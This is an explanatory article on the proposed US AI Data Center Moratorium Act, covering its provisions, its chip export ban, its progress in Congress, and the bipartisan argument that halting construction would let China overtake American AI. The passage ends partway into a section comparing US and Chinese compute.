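# The argument that Bernie Sanders's data center moratorium would help China, and the dispute over his panel with Chinese AI experts

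## Background: data centers, the contest with China and the first calls for a pause

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is a bill before the US Congress that would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on March 25, 2026. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Critics in both parties replied that a halt would let China catch up with the United States in AI or overtake it. The dispute widened in late April, when Fox News and senior Republicans attacked Sanders for inviting two Chinese experts on AI governance to join a US Capitol discussion by video from Beijing.

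Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats and is the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, leads the bill in the House of Representatives. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) included her among the party's possible presidential candidates for 2028.

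### Data centers and compute

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, that houses racks of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The United States has about 4,000, with another 3,000 on the way, according to an estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Aren’t the Enemy* (2026). Much of their work is unrelated to AI, including hospital records, 911 dispatch, payrolls and streamed films, according to a Seattle Times opinion piece, *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026). Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* put AI at about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, a share likely to grow substantially.

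An AI data center is a site full of specialized computers that train or run AI models and use a lot of electricity. When Seattle stopped taking applications for large data centers in 2026, it set the threshold at an electrical capacity of 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. The biggest AI sites need many times that.

A developer's compute, the computing power it has for training and running models, depends largely on the number and quality of its chips and the electricity to run them. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model to make it better at predicting text or solving problems, and can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Answering one question with the finished model takes far less compute, but a company with hundreds of millions of users needs a great deal for that too. More compute has generally produced better models, so the developers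 of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are the ones with very large data centers. A halt to construction would limit growth, but existing sites would keep running.

Compute is also where the US government has tried to slow China. Its export controls limit sales abroad of advanced AI chips and the equipment that contains them. Asterisk argues that such controls help preserve the American lead in the short run but can, over a longer period, push China to use chips more efficiently and develop its own suppliers.

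### Why politicians speak of a race

American politicians commonly describe AI as a race with China, and they give commercial and military reasons for wanting to win it. The conservative columnist Rich Lowry (2025) made both arguments in *Bernie Sanders’ plan would sabotage future*. He argued that a company that gets people used to its product earns revenue, spends it on research and so stays ahead, and he wanted that company to be American. For the military case, he cited the Second World War, when Germany combined fast-moving forces with radio and Britain used radar against German bombers. If these arguments are right, the size of the American lead and the speed at which China could close it matter a great deal, but Lowry estimated neither.

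Democrats also use the language of a race, though some distrust it. After a trip to Silicon Valley, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote that he "could divine very few 'American values'" guiding AI development there, Axios reported. Murphy was questioning the often unstated premise that a win for American companies is a win for the values Americans would like AI to reflect.

### From a campaign about water and power to a campaign about AI

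Calls to pause AI are older than the campaign against data centers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not stop. The demand to halt data center construction came instead from people who lived near the sites and from environmental groups. Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina, among other states, have passed temporary bans since August 2025, according to Noor's Guardian report, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

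On October 23, 2025, the national environmental organization Food & Water Watch followed these local efforts with a call for a nationwide halt to the approval and construction of large new data centers. In *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025), it said it was probably the first national group to do so. It based its case on resource use, projecting that data centers supporting AI could use 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2028, enough for more than 28 million American households, and 720 billion gallons of water for cooling.

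On December 8 the group sent Congress a letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). According to Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), more than 230 organizations signed it. They included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Our Revolution, a group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. The signers wanted the halt to last until "adequate regulations" were in place. They cited electricity, water, climate change and household bills. Their one point about AI itself was an AI executive's prediction that it could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Neither the October statement nor the letter mentioned China.

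The letter attributed a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024 largely to data centers. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, cited a 2025 analysis by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which concluded that data centers were not the main cause of rising prices and could even lower them by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more customers. But Noor cited a Bloomberg analysis in which power costs had risen by 267 percent over five years in some regions where data centers cluster. Both findings can be true, since data centers could raise prices sharply in a few places but only modestly across the country.

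Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on December 16. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reported that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. "This moratorium will give democracy a chance to catch up," he said in a video. He talked about jobs and children's development but, as Davidson noted, did not mention the effects on the climate. The building boom also faced opposition in Republican strongholds. *A grassroots NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds* (Roytburg, 2025), also published on December 16, described residents' anger over diesel exhaust and energy costs.

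Rules on water use and electricity tariffs could meet most of the complaints in the December letter without slowing AI development much, but Sanders objected to the speed itself. A government that deliberately slows AI down has to consider what happens if rivals such as China do not, and his critics raised that point within days.

### The China objection before the bill

Marchand made the argument on December 20, 2025, in Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ Data Center Ban Would Cripple America and Empower China*. He wrote that American leadership in AI would be impossible without the country's network of more than 4,000 data centers, and that politicians who stopped their construction would "cede leadership to hostile countries like China". He also cited private AI investment of nearly $500 billion in the United States, more than in China, Japan, Canada, Britain and the European Union combined.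 That figure shows how much the country has staked on AI, but a lead that large might also survive a pause of some length.

Lowry's column, which Jewish World Review carried on December 22, likened Sanders's plan to cutting off rocket fuel in a space race. Lowry also predicted that American companies would build overseas if they could not build at home. That prediction weakens the comparison, because companies that moved their data centers abroad would still have their compute. The United States would lose investment and some control over the sites, but China would gain much less than the rocket fuel comparison implies.

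After Sanders took his call from social media to the Sunday television shows, a Washington Examiner column, *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, objected that any American slowdown "would not be reciprocated". The column described AI dominance as a national objective for Beijing, tied to its military and intelligence services. It added that powerful countries tend to set safety standards and international rules, so a country that gave up its lead would also give up its influence over how others use AI.

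This is an argument against a unilateral pause, which one country adopts whether or not others do. It does not settle the case for a reciprocal pause, in which each country stops only if the others do too and there is some way to check. The column gave thin evidence that China would refuse. It said that no serious analyst believes China is debating a pause over "local zoning disputes or electricity prices", which is plausible, but it was responding at that point to Sanders's worry that AI would soon be smarter than people. A government might ignore concerns about zoning and electricity prices and still be willing to negotiate over AI that is smarter than people.

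Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, soon raised the same objection in an op-ed published on February 9, 2026, which his office posted as *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026). "Slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century," he wrote. He said little more about China and spent most of the op-ed on an alternative. He argued that AI companies want speed most, so Congress should offer a single, faster permitting process and ask for something in return. The quickest approvals would go to companies that build their own small grids or pay for the grid improvements their sites require. He also proposed tax credits to encourage employers to train workers. Liccardo accepted that AI could worsen job losses and raise electricity bills, so he differed from Sanders mainly in treating the building boom as a source of bargaining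 power rather than a danger to stop.

Two days later, on February 11, the Washington Post's editorial board called the moratorium "Bernie Sanders' worst idea yet". According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the board accused politicians of "fearmongering" about water and said Sanders should be "ecstatic" about what AI could do for workers. The conservative Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum* (2026) quoted the editorial's line that a national ban "would make the Luddites look good", referring to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Neither account attributes an argument about China to the editorial, but Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026) lists competition with China among the standard reasons the Post's opinion pages give for wanting more data centers.

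Sanders answered on February 12 by pointing to the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. *Bernie Sanders Questions Jeff Bezos' Motives Over Amazon's $200 Billion AI Spending* (Gairola, 2026) reported that Amazon expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments in 2026. The editorial had disclosed Amazon's investment in AI. Bezos's interest is a reason to read the Post's argument carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right. Liccardo, who owns neither a newspaper nor a cloud company, had reached the same verdict on the moratorium.

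### Denver, and the White House's answer

On February 23 the mayor of Denver announced a moratorium on data centers in the city, and Sanders treated it as vindication. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement from his Senate office, he said that people had seen the proposal as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea" a few months before, and added, "Well, not anymore." He now acknowledged the local complaints about land, water and electricity, but his larger reasons were that AI would probably eliminate tens of millions of jobs and that some experts feared it could soon become smarter than humans and escape their control. He did not mention China, although his critics had been raising it for two months.

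Even so, support for the idea was growing. By late March, Noor reported, at least 11 states were considering their own restrictions, and two progressive House Democrats, Maxwell Frost of Florida and Pramila Jayapal of Washington, had joined the call for a federal halt.

The Trump administration also saw that voters were uneasy about data centers, and tried to reassure them without slowing construction. On March 4 it announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promised not to pass the cost of their power on to consumers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Critics called the pledges unenforceable.

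On March 20, five days before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, the White House sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It recommended that Congress write the protection for household electricity bills into law and speed up federal permits so that developers could generate power at their own sites and build faster. States would lose the power to regulate AI development but keep their zoning laws, including control over where AI infrastructure goes, which would apparently have left room for local halts like Denver's.

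The framework refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" but does not name China. The accompanying White House announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), opens with a commitment to "winning the AI race". Sanders wanted construction to wait until Congress had regulated AI, while the administration wanted to speed it up and advised Congress to leave regulation to existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body.

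## What the bill of March 2026 would do

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 4214 on March 25, the day he and Ocasio-Cortez announced it. The official text, the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has four sections. Section 1 gives the title, and section 2 lists findings, which state the reasons for the bill and have no legal force of their own. Section 3 would impose the moratorium, and section 4 would ban exports of computing hardware. Ending the moratorium would not end the export ban.

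### Which sites the halt would cover

Section 3 defines an AI data center as all the buildings and equipment, including server racks, on a single site or on connected sites under the same ownership or control. The site must also pass one of two tests.

Under one test, a site of any size qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale". The bill does not define "at scale", so it is unclear whether it would cover a university with a few hundred AI chips.

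The other test is based on a site's physical features. The site must have a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, close to the threshold Seattle chose. It must also have liquid cooling that reaches individual components or be able to deliver at least 20 kilowatts, roughly the load of 16 homes, to a single rack of servers. Because this test does not mention AI, the halt would cover a bank's large liquid-cooled site even if the bank never trained a model. Asterisk called the definition overbroad for this reason, noting that ordinary corporate and cloud data centers have the same features.

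From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading of these sites "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means that companies would also have to stop work already under way. The bill makes no exception for projects that already have permits or financing.

The bill does not define "upgrading" either, so it is less clear how much owners could change the sites they already run. Its definition of a data center includes equipment and racks, so replacing old chips with a faster generation could well count as an upgrade. This matters to the dispute over China because if companies could put better chips in their existing buildings, American compute would keep growing during the halt, though more slowly. If they could not, compute inside the United States would stay close to its level on the day the law took effect.

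The Secretary of Energy would check compliance and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on obeying the law. The bill sets no fines or criminal penalties. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. Each report would have to certify that the site had used no federal, state or local subsidy, but the bill has no provision for existing sites that have already taken one.

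### What would end the halt

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers;
- the American people share in the wealth that AI companies generate;
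- data centers built or upgraded after the halt do not raise consumers' utility bills;
- those data centers do not worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- the communities they would affect can approve or reject them;
- they receive no government subsidy;
- they create union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements.

Only the first condition concerns the safety of AI itself. The moratorium would have no set end date, and no agency could lift it. Building could restart only after Congress passed laws that met all eight conditions and expressly stated that the moratorium was over.

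Some of the conditions, read literally, are close to impossible to meet. It is hard to see how any law could ensure that a large industrial building does no harm to the environment. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary law without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The practical obstacle would be getting a repeal through both chambers and past the president.

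Congress can be slow to meet such conditions. Members of both parties wanted to protect households from data centers' energy costs, but Congress still had not passed a law to do so. In September the House passed a bipartisan bill to make data centers cover these costs, as Merino (2026) reported in *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*. Senator Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, had a bill with the same aim, and President Trump said he would have signed it. It failed to get through the Senate, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

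### The export ban

Section 4 is the most relevant to the argument about China. It would require the Secretary of Commerce, from the date of enactment, to prohibit exports of computing hardware for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would lift the moratorium. The ban would also cover reexports, in which a buyer ships the hardware on to another foreign country, and transfers to a new user or purpose within the same country.

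The ban would apply to semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product that contains them, including computers, networking equipment and data storage. It is limited by intended use, so it would not cover an office laptop. But it has no performance threshold, so an old chip bound for a large AI site would be banned along with the newest ones. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), describes a ban on "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware", but the words "US-origin" and "advanced" do not appear in section 4 of the bill.

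The section does not name China either. Noor reported that the ban would apply to China, which follows from the wording if China has no comparable laws. The same test of domestic law would apply to Britain, Japan and every other American ally. The section lists no exempt countries and does not let the president or the Commerce Department grant waivers.

To qualify, a country would need laws comparable to the ones on the list above. The United States has not passed those laws itself, so Commerce officials would have to compare foreign statutes with a description of them. The bill does not define "comparable" or specify whether a country must match all eight conditions or only some of them.

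Whether South Korea would qualify could depend on how strictly the secretary interprets the bill. In January 2026 the country brought in an AI Basic Act, which it claims is the world's first comprehensive set of AI laws. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, the rules include human oversight of AI in "high-impact" areas and labels on AI-generated material. A lenient secretary might accept that as comparable on safety, but a strict one would also look for community vetoes, union labor and the sharing of AI wealth. Few countries, if any, would meet the stricter standard at first.

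The bill defines an AI data center only for the purposes of section 3, but section 4 also uses the term, without defining it. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether the 20-megawatt test applies abroad.

The export ban would cover sales to anyone in a country that did not qualify, including American companies. A company barred from building in Virginia could not send American hardware to its own new site in Malaysia unless Malaysia had comparable laws. Lowry had predicted that a moratorium would push construction overseas, and Asterisk interpreted section 4 as an attempt to prevent this. The section's success would depend on how much of the chip supply the United States controls.

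But section 4 would not require any other country to stop building. A country that passed comparable laws could import American chips and fill new data centers with them while construction in the United States was still halted. The export ban also has no end date, so it would remain in force after Congress lifted the moratorium.

### The claim that the bill would stop a race

Sanders's office presented the export ban as the bill's answer to international competition. It wrote that the bill "will stop a global race" to be the first country to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. *Section by Section* describes the purpose more modestly, as promoting "global AI safety coordination".

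The modest version is closer to what the bill contains. The bill gives governments that want American hardware a reason to regulate AI, but it does not direct the president to negotiate with China or anyone else, and it creates no means of checking what other countries build. A government could instead buy or make its chips elsewhere, in which case the race would continue with the United States building less.

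Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version in June in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The announcement dropped the claim about a race and mentioned the export ban in a single sentence near the end. In the list of things that harmful AI products might threaten, it replaced "the future of humanity", which the sponsors had used in March, with "long-term economic and social stability". The House bill itself kept the original phrase.

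The bill's findings are in tension with the halt. They list warnings from technology executives and researchers, then examples of leaders who, in Sanders's words, "have called for regulation and reasonable pauses", including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to the findings, Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

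Hassabis and Amodei had discussed the idea in January at Davos, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland. Transformer reported that an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and he answered, "I think so." He said such a pause would need "international collaboration". Amodei agreed that a slower pace would be better for the world, but thought it would be "very hard" to reach an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down.

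Both executives were describing a reciprocal pause, while the halt in section 3 is unilateral and would begin on the day of enactment. Their statements therefore support negotiating a pause but give little support to the halt Sanders proposed. If anything, the statements help his critics, since both executives wanted assurance about other countries first.

Other statements in the findings are more consistent with the bill. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, said in 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, and the quoted remark includes no condition about other countries. The March 2023 open letter called for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors", but it also said governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not quickly agree on one, which comes close to an argument for acting first.

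### Progress in Congress

The Senate sent S. 4214 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day Sanders introduced it. That same day, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report PBS carried as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). At the end of August, the legislation tracker LegiScan still listed no further action on its page *US SB4214* (2026).

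Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. It had nine original cosponsors, all Democrats: Jim McGovern, Rashida Tlaib, Bonnie Watson Coleman, Adelita Grijalva, Terri Sewell, Jesús García, Dan Goldman, Steve Cohen and André Carson. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls on chips.

By the end of August five more Democrats had signed on, bringing the total to 14, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). They were LaMonica McIver, Maxine Waters, Mark DeSaulnier, Shomari Figures and Kweisi Mfume. Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal, who had called for a federal halt before the bill existed, had not signed on. Neither House committee had acted.

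The midterm elections in November improved the bill's prospects somewhat, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Sanders wrote afterwards that there were "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, also came to support the idea. Newsweek reported on November 13 that he wanted his party to act on a data center moratorium before it lost its Senate majority.

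On November 17, a group of House Democrats urged passage of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill at a Food & Water Watch press conference outside the Capitol. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) named among the speakers McGovern, Chellie Pingree of Maine, and two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. McGovern is the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which helps decide which bills reach a vote.

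Hamawy and Lawrence cannot vote until the new Congress meets in January 2027. Both versions of the bill lapse when the current Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bill would then need the signature of a president who wants data centers built faster, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

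## The objection that a halt would give China the lead

On March 25, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, two Democratic senators objected that it would help China. Trump administration officials, free-market think tanks and the data center industry opposed the bill too, but several of these critics hardly mentioned China.

### Who argued from China

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said at an Axios conference that a moratorium "would be idiocy" and "simply means China is going to move quicker," Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* reported. He also called the idea that anyone could put the AI genie back in the bottle "a ridiculous premise." Warner had reasons at home to take either side, since Virginia has one of the country's largest concentrations of data centers, but anger over rising power prices helped Democrats win elections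 there in 2025, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

On X, Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania posted a screenshot of a headline about the bill and wrote, "A moratorium is China First," a play on President Trump's slogan "America First." Fox News also quoted him as saying that "the emerging chassis of AI must be built by America." Fetterman endorsed Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's warning that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China. Burgum also called it "a complete capitulation," according to The Washington Times (2026).

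David Sacks, a technology investor who was advising Trump on AI, described the proposal as "stopping progress completely so China wins the AI race", according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Clash* (2026), which credits Business Insider. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, took a softer line at the conference where Warner spoke. When Axios pressed him on voters' fears about AI, he repeatedly cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and the companies' promise to "build, bring or buy their own power". Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026) does not report him making any argument about China.

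Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested renaming the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, co-chairs the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group. He wrote in Townhall's *How Bernie Sanders Wins the AI Race — for China* that China would invest $70 billion in new data centers in 2026 and that a moratorium would slow the United States while "handing over the reins to Beijing".

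Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* links the bill's lack of progress in Congress to concern in both parties about ceding AI development to China. But Brookings notes that Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium, and that Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, has supported one in her state.

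### Critics who argued from other costs

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, had the most direct stake in the bill but said the least about China. Its senior director of federal affairs, Cy McNeill, said that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity, slow critical services", eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and reduce local tax revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* has the fullest version of the statement, which credits American data centers with supporting 4.7 million jobs and generating $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. The statement alludes to foreign rivals only in a phrase about "our global competitiveness". McNeill's totals cover the whole industry in 2023. Existing sites would keep running under the bill, so the totals greatly overstate the jobs and tax revenue that would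 be lost by halting new construction.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, attacked the bill's logic. Its senior policy manager, Hodan Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, argued that the sponsors had started with the moratorium and then gathered fears to support it. She thought it inconsistent of Sanders to call technology billionaires untrustworthy and then rely on their warnings about catastrophe. But executives who say that their own products could be dangerous are usually speaking against their commercial interest, so a senator can distrust the industry's promises and still take its warnings seriously. (A warning about a product's power can also advertise it, which is a reason for some caution.)

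Omaar's better point was that a moratorium does not fit the harms it is meant to address. If Sanders cared about safety, she argued, he would propose evaluations of AI models, transparency rules and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If he cared about electricity bills, he would change how utilities divide their costs among customers. Omaar did not mention China, but her point strengthens the case of those who did. If narrower laws could prevent the same harms, Congress would have little reason to risk the American lead by passing a moratorium.

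AI-funded political committees also planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had backed a committee that was campaigning against supporters of strict AI regulation, but Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which wants more safeguards. At the press conference for the bill, Sanders suggested that "$150 million and more" in political spending explained why Congress had done so little about AI, NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reported. The spending may help explain the inaction, but it does not answer the argument about China.

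### The objection step by step

Most of these critics made the China objection in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. New data centers in the United States largely determine how fast American AI advances.
2. China would not pause if the United States did.
3. American companies could not make up for the lost construction elsewhere, either abroad or by getting more out of their existing sites.
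4. Falling behind China in AI would be worse than the harms a pause would prevent.

The conclusion is that Congress should not halt construction.

The first three premises of this argument show only that the American lead would shrink. Whether China would take the lead depends on how large the American lead is and how long the halt lasts. The bill's open-ended design helps the critics, since Congress was nowhere near passing the laws that would end the moratorium and projects could stall for years, according to Axios reporting that Hoodline summarized. If the United States is a few months ahead, a halt of that length could easily be enough for China to overtake it. If it is many years ahead, the critics would have to show that Congress would stay deadlocked for most of that time. In their reported remarks, Warner, Fetterman, Burgum and Sacks did not estimate the size of the lead.

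When Warner said China would "move quicker," he probably meant quicker than the United States, since an American halt would not in itself speed up construction in China. Graves makes a stronger claim in his Townhall column, that a moratorium would redirect investment to China. Some money might go there, but the bill's export ban would stop it from buying American chips for Chinese data centers.

Critics offered little evidence that China would refuse to pause. Graves's figure of $70 billion shows that China is building while the United States builds too, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer of a mutual halt. The figure is also only about a third of what Amazon alone expected to invest that year.

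The premise critics most often left out is that companies could not build elsewhere. Lowry even contradicted it by predicting that construction would move overseas. The export ban makes the premise more plausible, because it would keep American hardware out of new sites in most foreign countries. But the ban would also keep that hardware out of China, which could slow Chinese developers. Whether it strengthens the critics' case overall depends largely on how much China needs American chips.

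The bill is meant to prevent several very different harms, and the harm of falling behind China has to be weighed against each of them. An American halt would spare nearby residents the noise and water use of new sites whatever China did. Someone who cares mainly about those harms has to decide how much of the lead to give up to prevent them, and many people would probably not give up much.

The danger that AI could escape human control is different, because a system built in China could threaten Americans too. NOTUS reported that Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat" at the press conference. If he is right and China carried on alone, an American halt would only delay the danger, perhaps for about as long as China needed to reach the point where American developers had stopped. Sanders argued that a moratorium "will give us time" to understand the risks, and for a threat to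 human survival even a year or two could be valuable. The Washington Examiner column from the winter warned that once another country had won the race there would be "no pause button to press". The choice between these positions depends on whether Americans would use the time well and how much worse it would be for China to reach dangerous AI first.

### Economic, military and regulatory leads

Critics who warn that China would take the lead may mean that it would earn more from AI, gain a military advantage or set the rules that other countries follow. The evidence could support one of these fears and not the others.

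The economic version of the objection is the easiest to defend in a weak form. A halt would limit American companies' sales even if their models kept improving, and some of their customers could turn to Chinese companies. But only a very large loss would justify talk of surrender, and a government might reasonably accept a smaller share of the market in return for safer products or lower electricity bills.

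Burgum's talk of surrender and capitulation fits the military version better, though his quoted remarks do not identify any military use of AI. The Washington Examiner column had cited the links between China's civilian AI industry and its armed forces as a reason for concern. This version holds only if commercial frontier models matter a great deal in war and a lead in them lasts long enough for an army to use it. Congress could address part of the concern by exempting data centers that serve the armed forces, but that would not help American companies' sales.

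Liccardo had made the regulatory version of this objection most directly in February. Donald Kimball made a related argument in *POINT*, an op-ed for InsideSources, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers. He conceded that worries about AI "aren't baseless" but called a moratorium a gift to China. He argued that global adoption is critical to winning the race, and suggested that it may matter more than having the best-performing hardware and models. A country could have the most capable AI and still lose the race if its rival's products were cheaper or easier to get.

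The export ban strengthens Kimball's argument because it would make it harder for American companies to serve foreign customers from local data centers. But the ban is also an attempt to set world standards. Asterisk objected to this, arguing that the United States should not use up its "narrow lead" pressing American labor and environmental priorities on "unwilling partners". A ban that required only AI safety laws from other countries would largely avoid that criticism.

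### Guardrails without a halt

Warner and Fetterman both accepted that the government should regulate AI. In his "China First" post, Fetterman wrote that the country could put "appropriate guardrails in place without handing the win on AI to China". Warner said the use of AI for mass surveillance, or for weapons that act without a human decision, should be a matter of policy and not left to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alone. According to Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear*, he also told AI companies to take the public's fears seriously or face "both the left and the right's pitchforks".

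Sacks and Graves used competition with China as a reason to avoid much of the regulation that Sanders wanted, not only the halt in construction. At Davos in January, Sacks had complained about the number of state AI laws and said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reported that Sacks also feared a "fit of pessimism" about AI, and gave Sanders's call for a moratorium as an example. Graves attacked the bill's requirement for federal review of AI products before their release, asking whether China would "wait on the U.S. government."

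The two Democratic senators agreed with Sanders more than their insults suggested. They thought Congress could pass many of the protections he wanted while companies kept building. But a federal review of each new model would also delay American releases, so a milder form of their objection applies to their own position. Neither senator explained in these remarks how much delay would be acceptable.

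Sanders doubted that Congress would act without pressure. He told the Washington Post that Congress had done "virtually nothing to control AI and robotics". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action, said that if the White House failed to get the light regulation it wanted, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." A halt would give the industry a strong reason to want a law quickly, which a promise of later guardrails does not. But it would put the American lead at risk until Congress passed one.

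### Sanders's first reply

A reporter raised the China objection at the March 25 press conference. Fox News reported that Sanders answered that "in a sane world" American leaders would work with the leaders of China and other countries "so that we don't go over the edge" and create a technology that could destroy humanity.

With this reply, Sanders challenged the premise that China would not pause. He was suggesting that China's conduct depends partly on what the United States proposes, and that both governments have a reason to avoid a technology that could kill their own people. He was also implying that the critics were wrong to treat losing the race as the worst outcome, because neither country would win a race that ended in disaster.

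But Sanders described a reciprocal pause, so his answer does little to defend the unilateral one in the bill. His words "in a sane world" suggest that he did not expect such a meeting soon. If talks failed or never began, the United States would be in the position that Warner and Fetterman warned about.

Senator Bernie Sanders could also argue that halting first might show China that the United States was serious about a deal, though it would also give up something American negotiators could have traded for a Chinese halt. His office relied instead on the export ban, which it said would stop the race. The ban is a better defense of a unilateral halt than his answer at the press conference, because it would put at least some pressure on other governments from the start. It would work on China only if Beijing valued American chips more than its freedom to develop AI as it liked.

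Other supporters of the bill focused on domestic harms in statements that Noor quoted. Camden Weber of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, cited diesel fumes, drinking water and electricity bills. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch questioned whether the industry could ever operate without doing serious harm. Neither mentioned China in the quoted remarks, but someone who shares Jones's doubt would have less reason to worry about falling behind it.

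Ocasio-Cortez presented the halt as temporary. She said at the press conference that once companies were providing their own energy, investing in infrastructure and no longer free riding on the public, "then we can continue to develop and explore this technology". A short halt would reduce the American lead much less than a long one, and Congress might be able to settle those issues in a single law. But the bill sets several other conditions, so construction could remain halted long after companies had met the ones she named.

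## Would a US halt let China catch up? Chips, electricity and models

A one-year halt in data center construction would probably leave the United States with at least three times as much compute as China. A halt of three to five years could let China catch up, and the bill sets no limit on the length of the halt. These estimates depend mainly on how many chips China can make or buy, and on whether American companies could put new chips into existing buildings. China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in compute, so its models could catch up sooner.

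### The American lead in compute

Nvidia, the American company whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, began shipping its H100 chip in 2022. Researchers now use the H100 as a unit of computing power. A country has one million H100-equivalents if its chips, old and new, can together perform as many operations per second as one million H100s.

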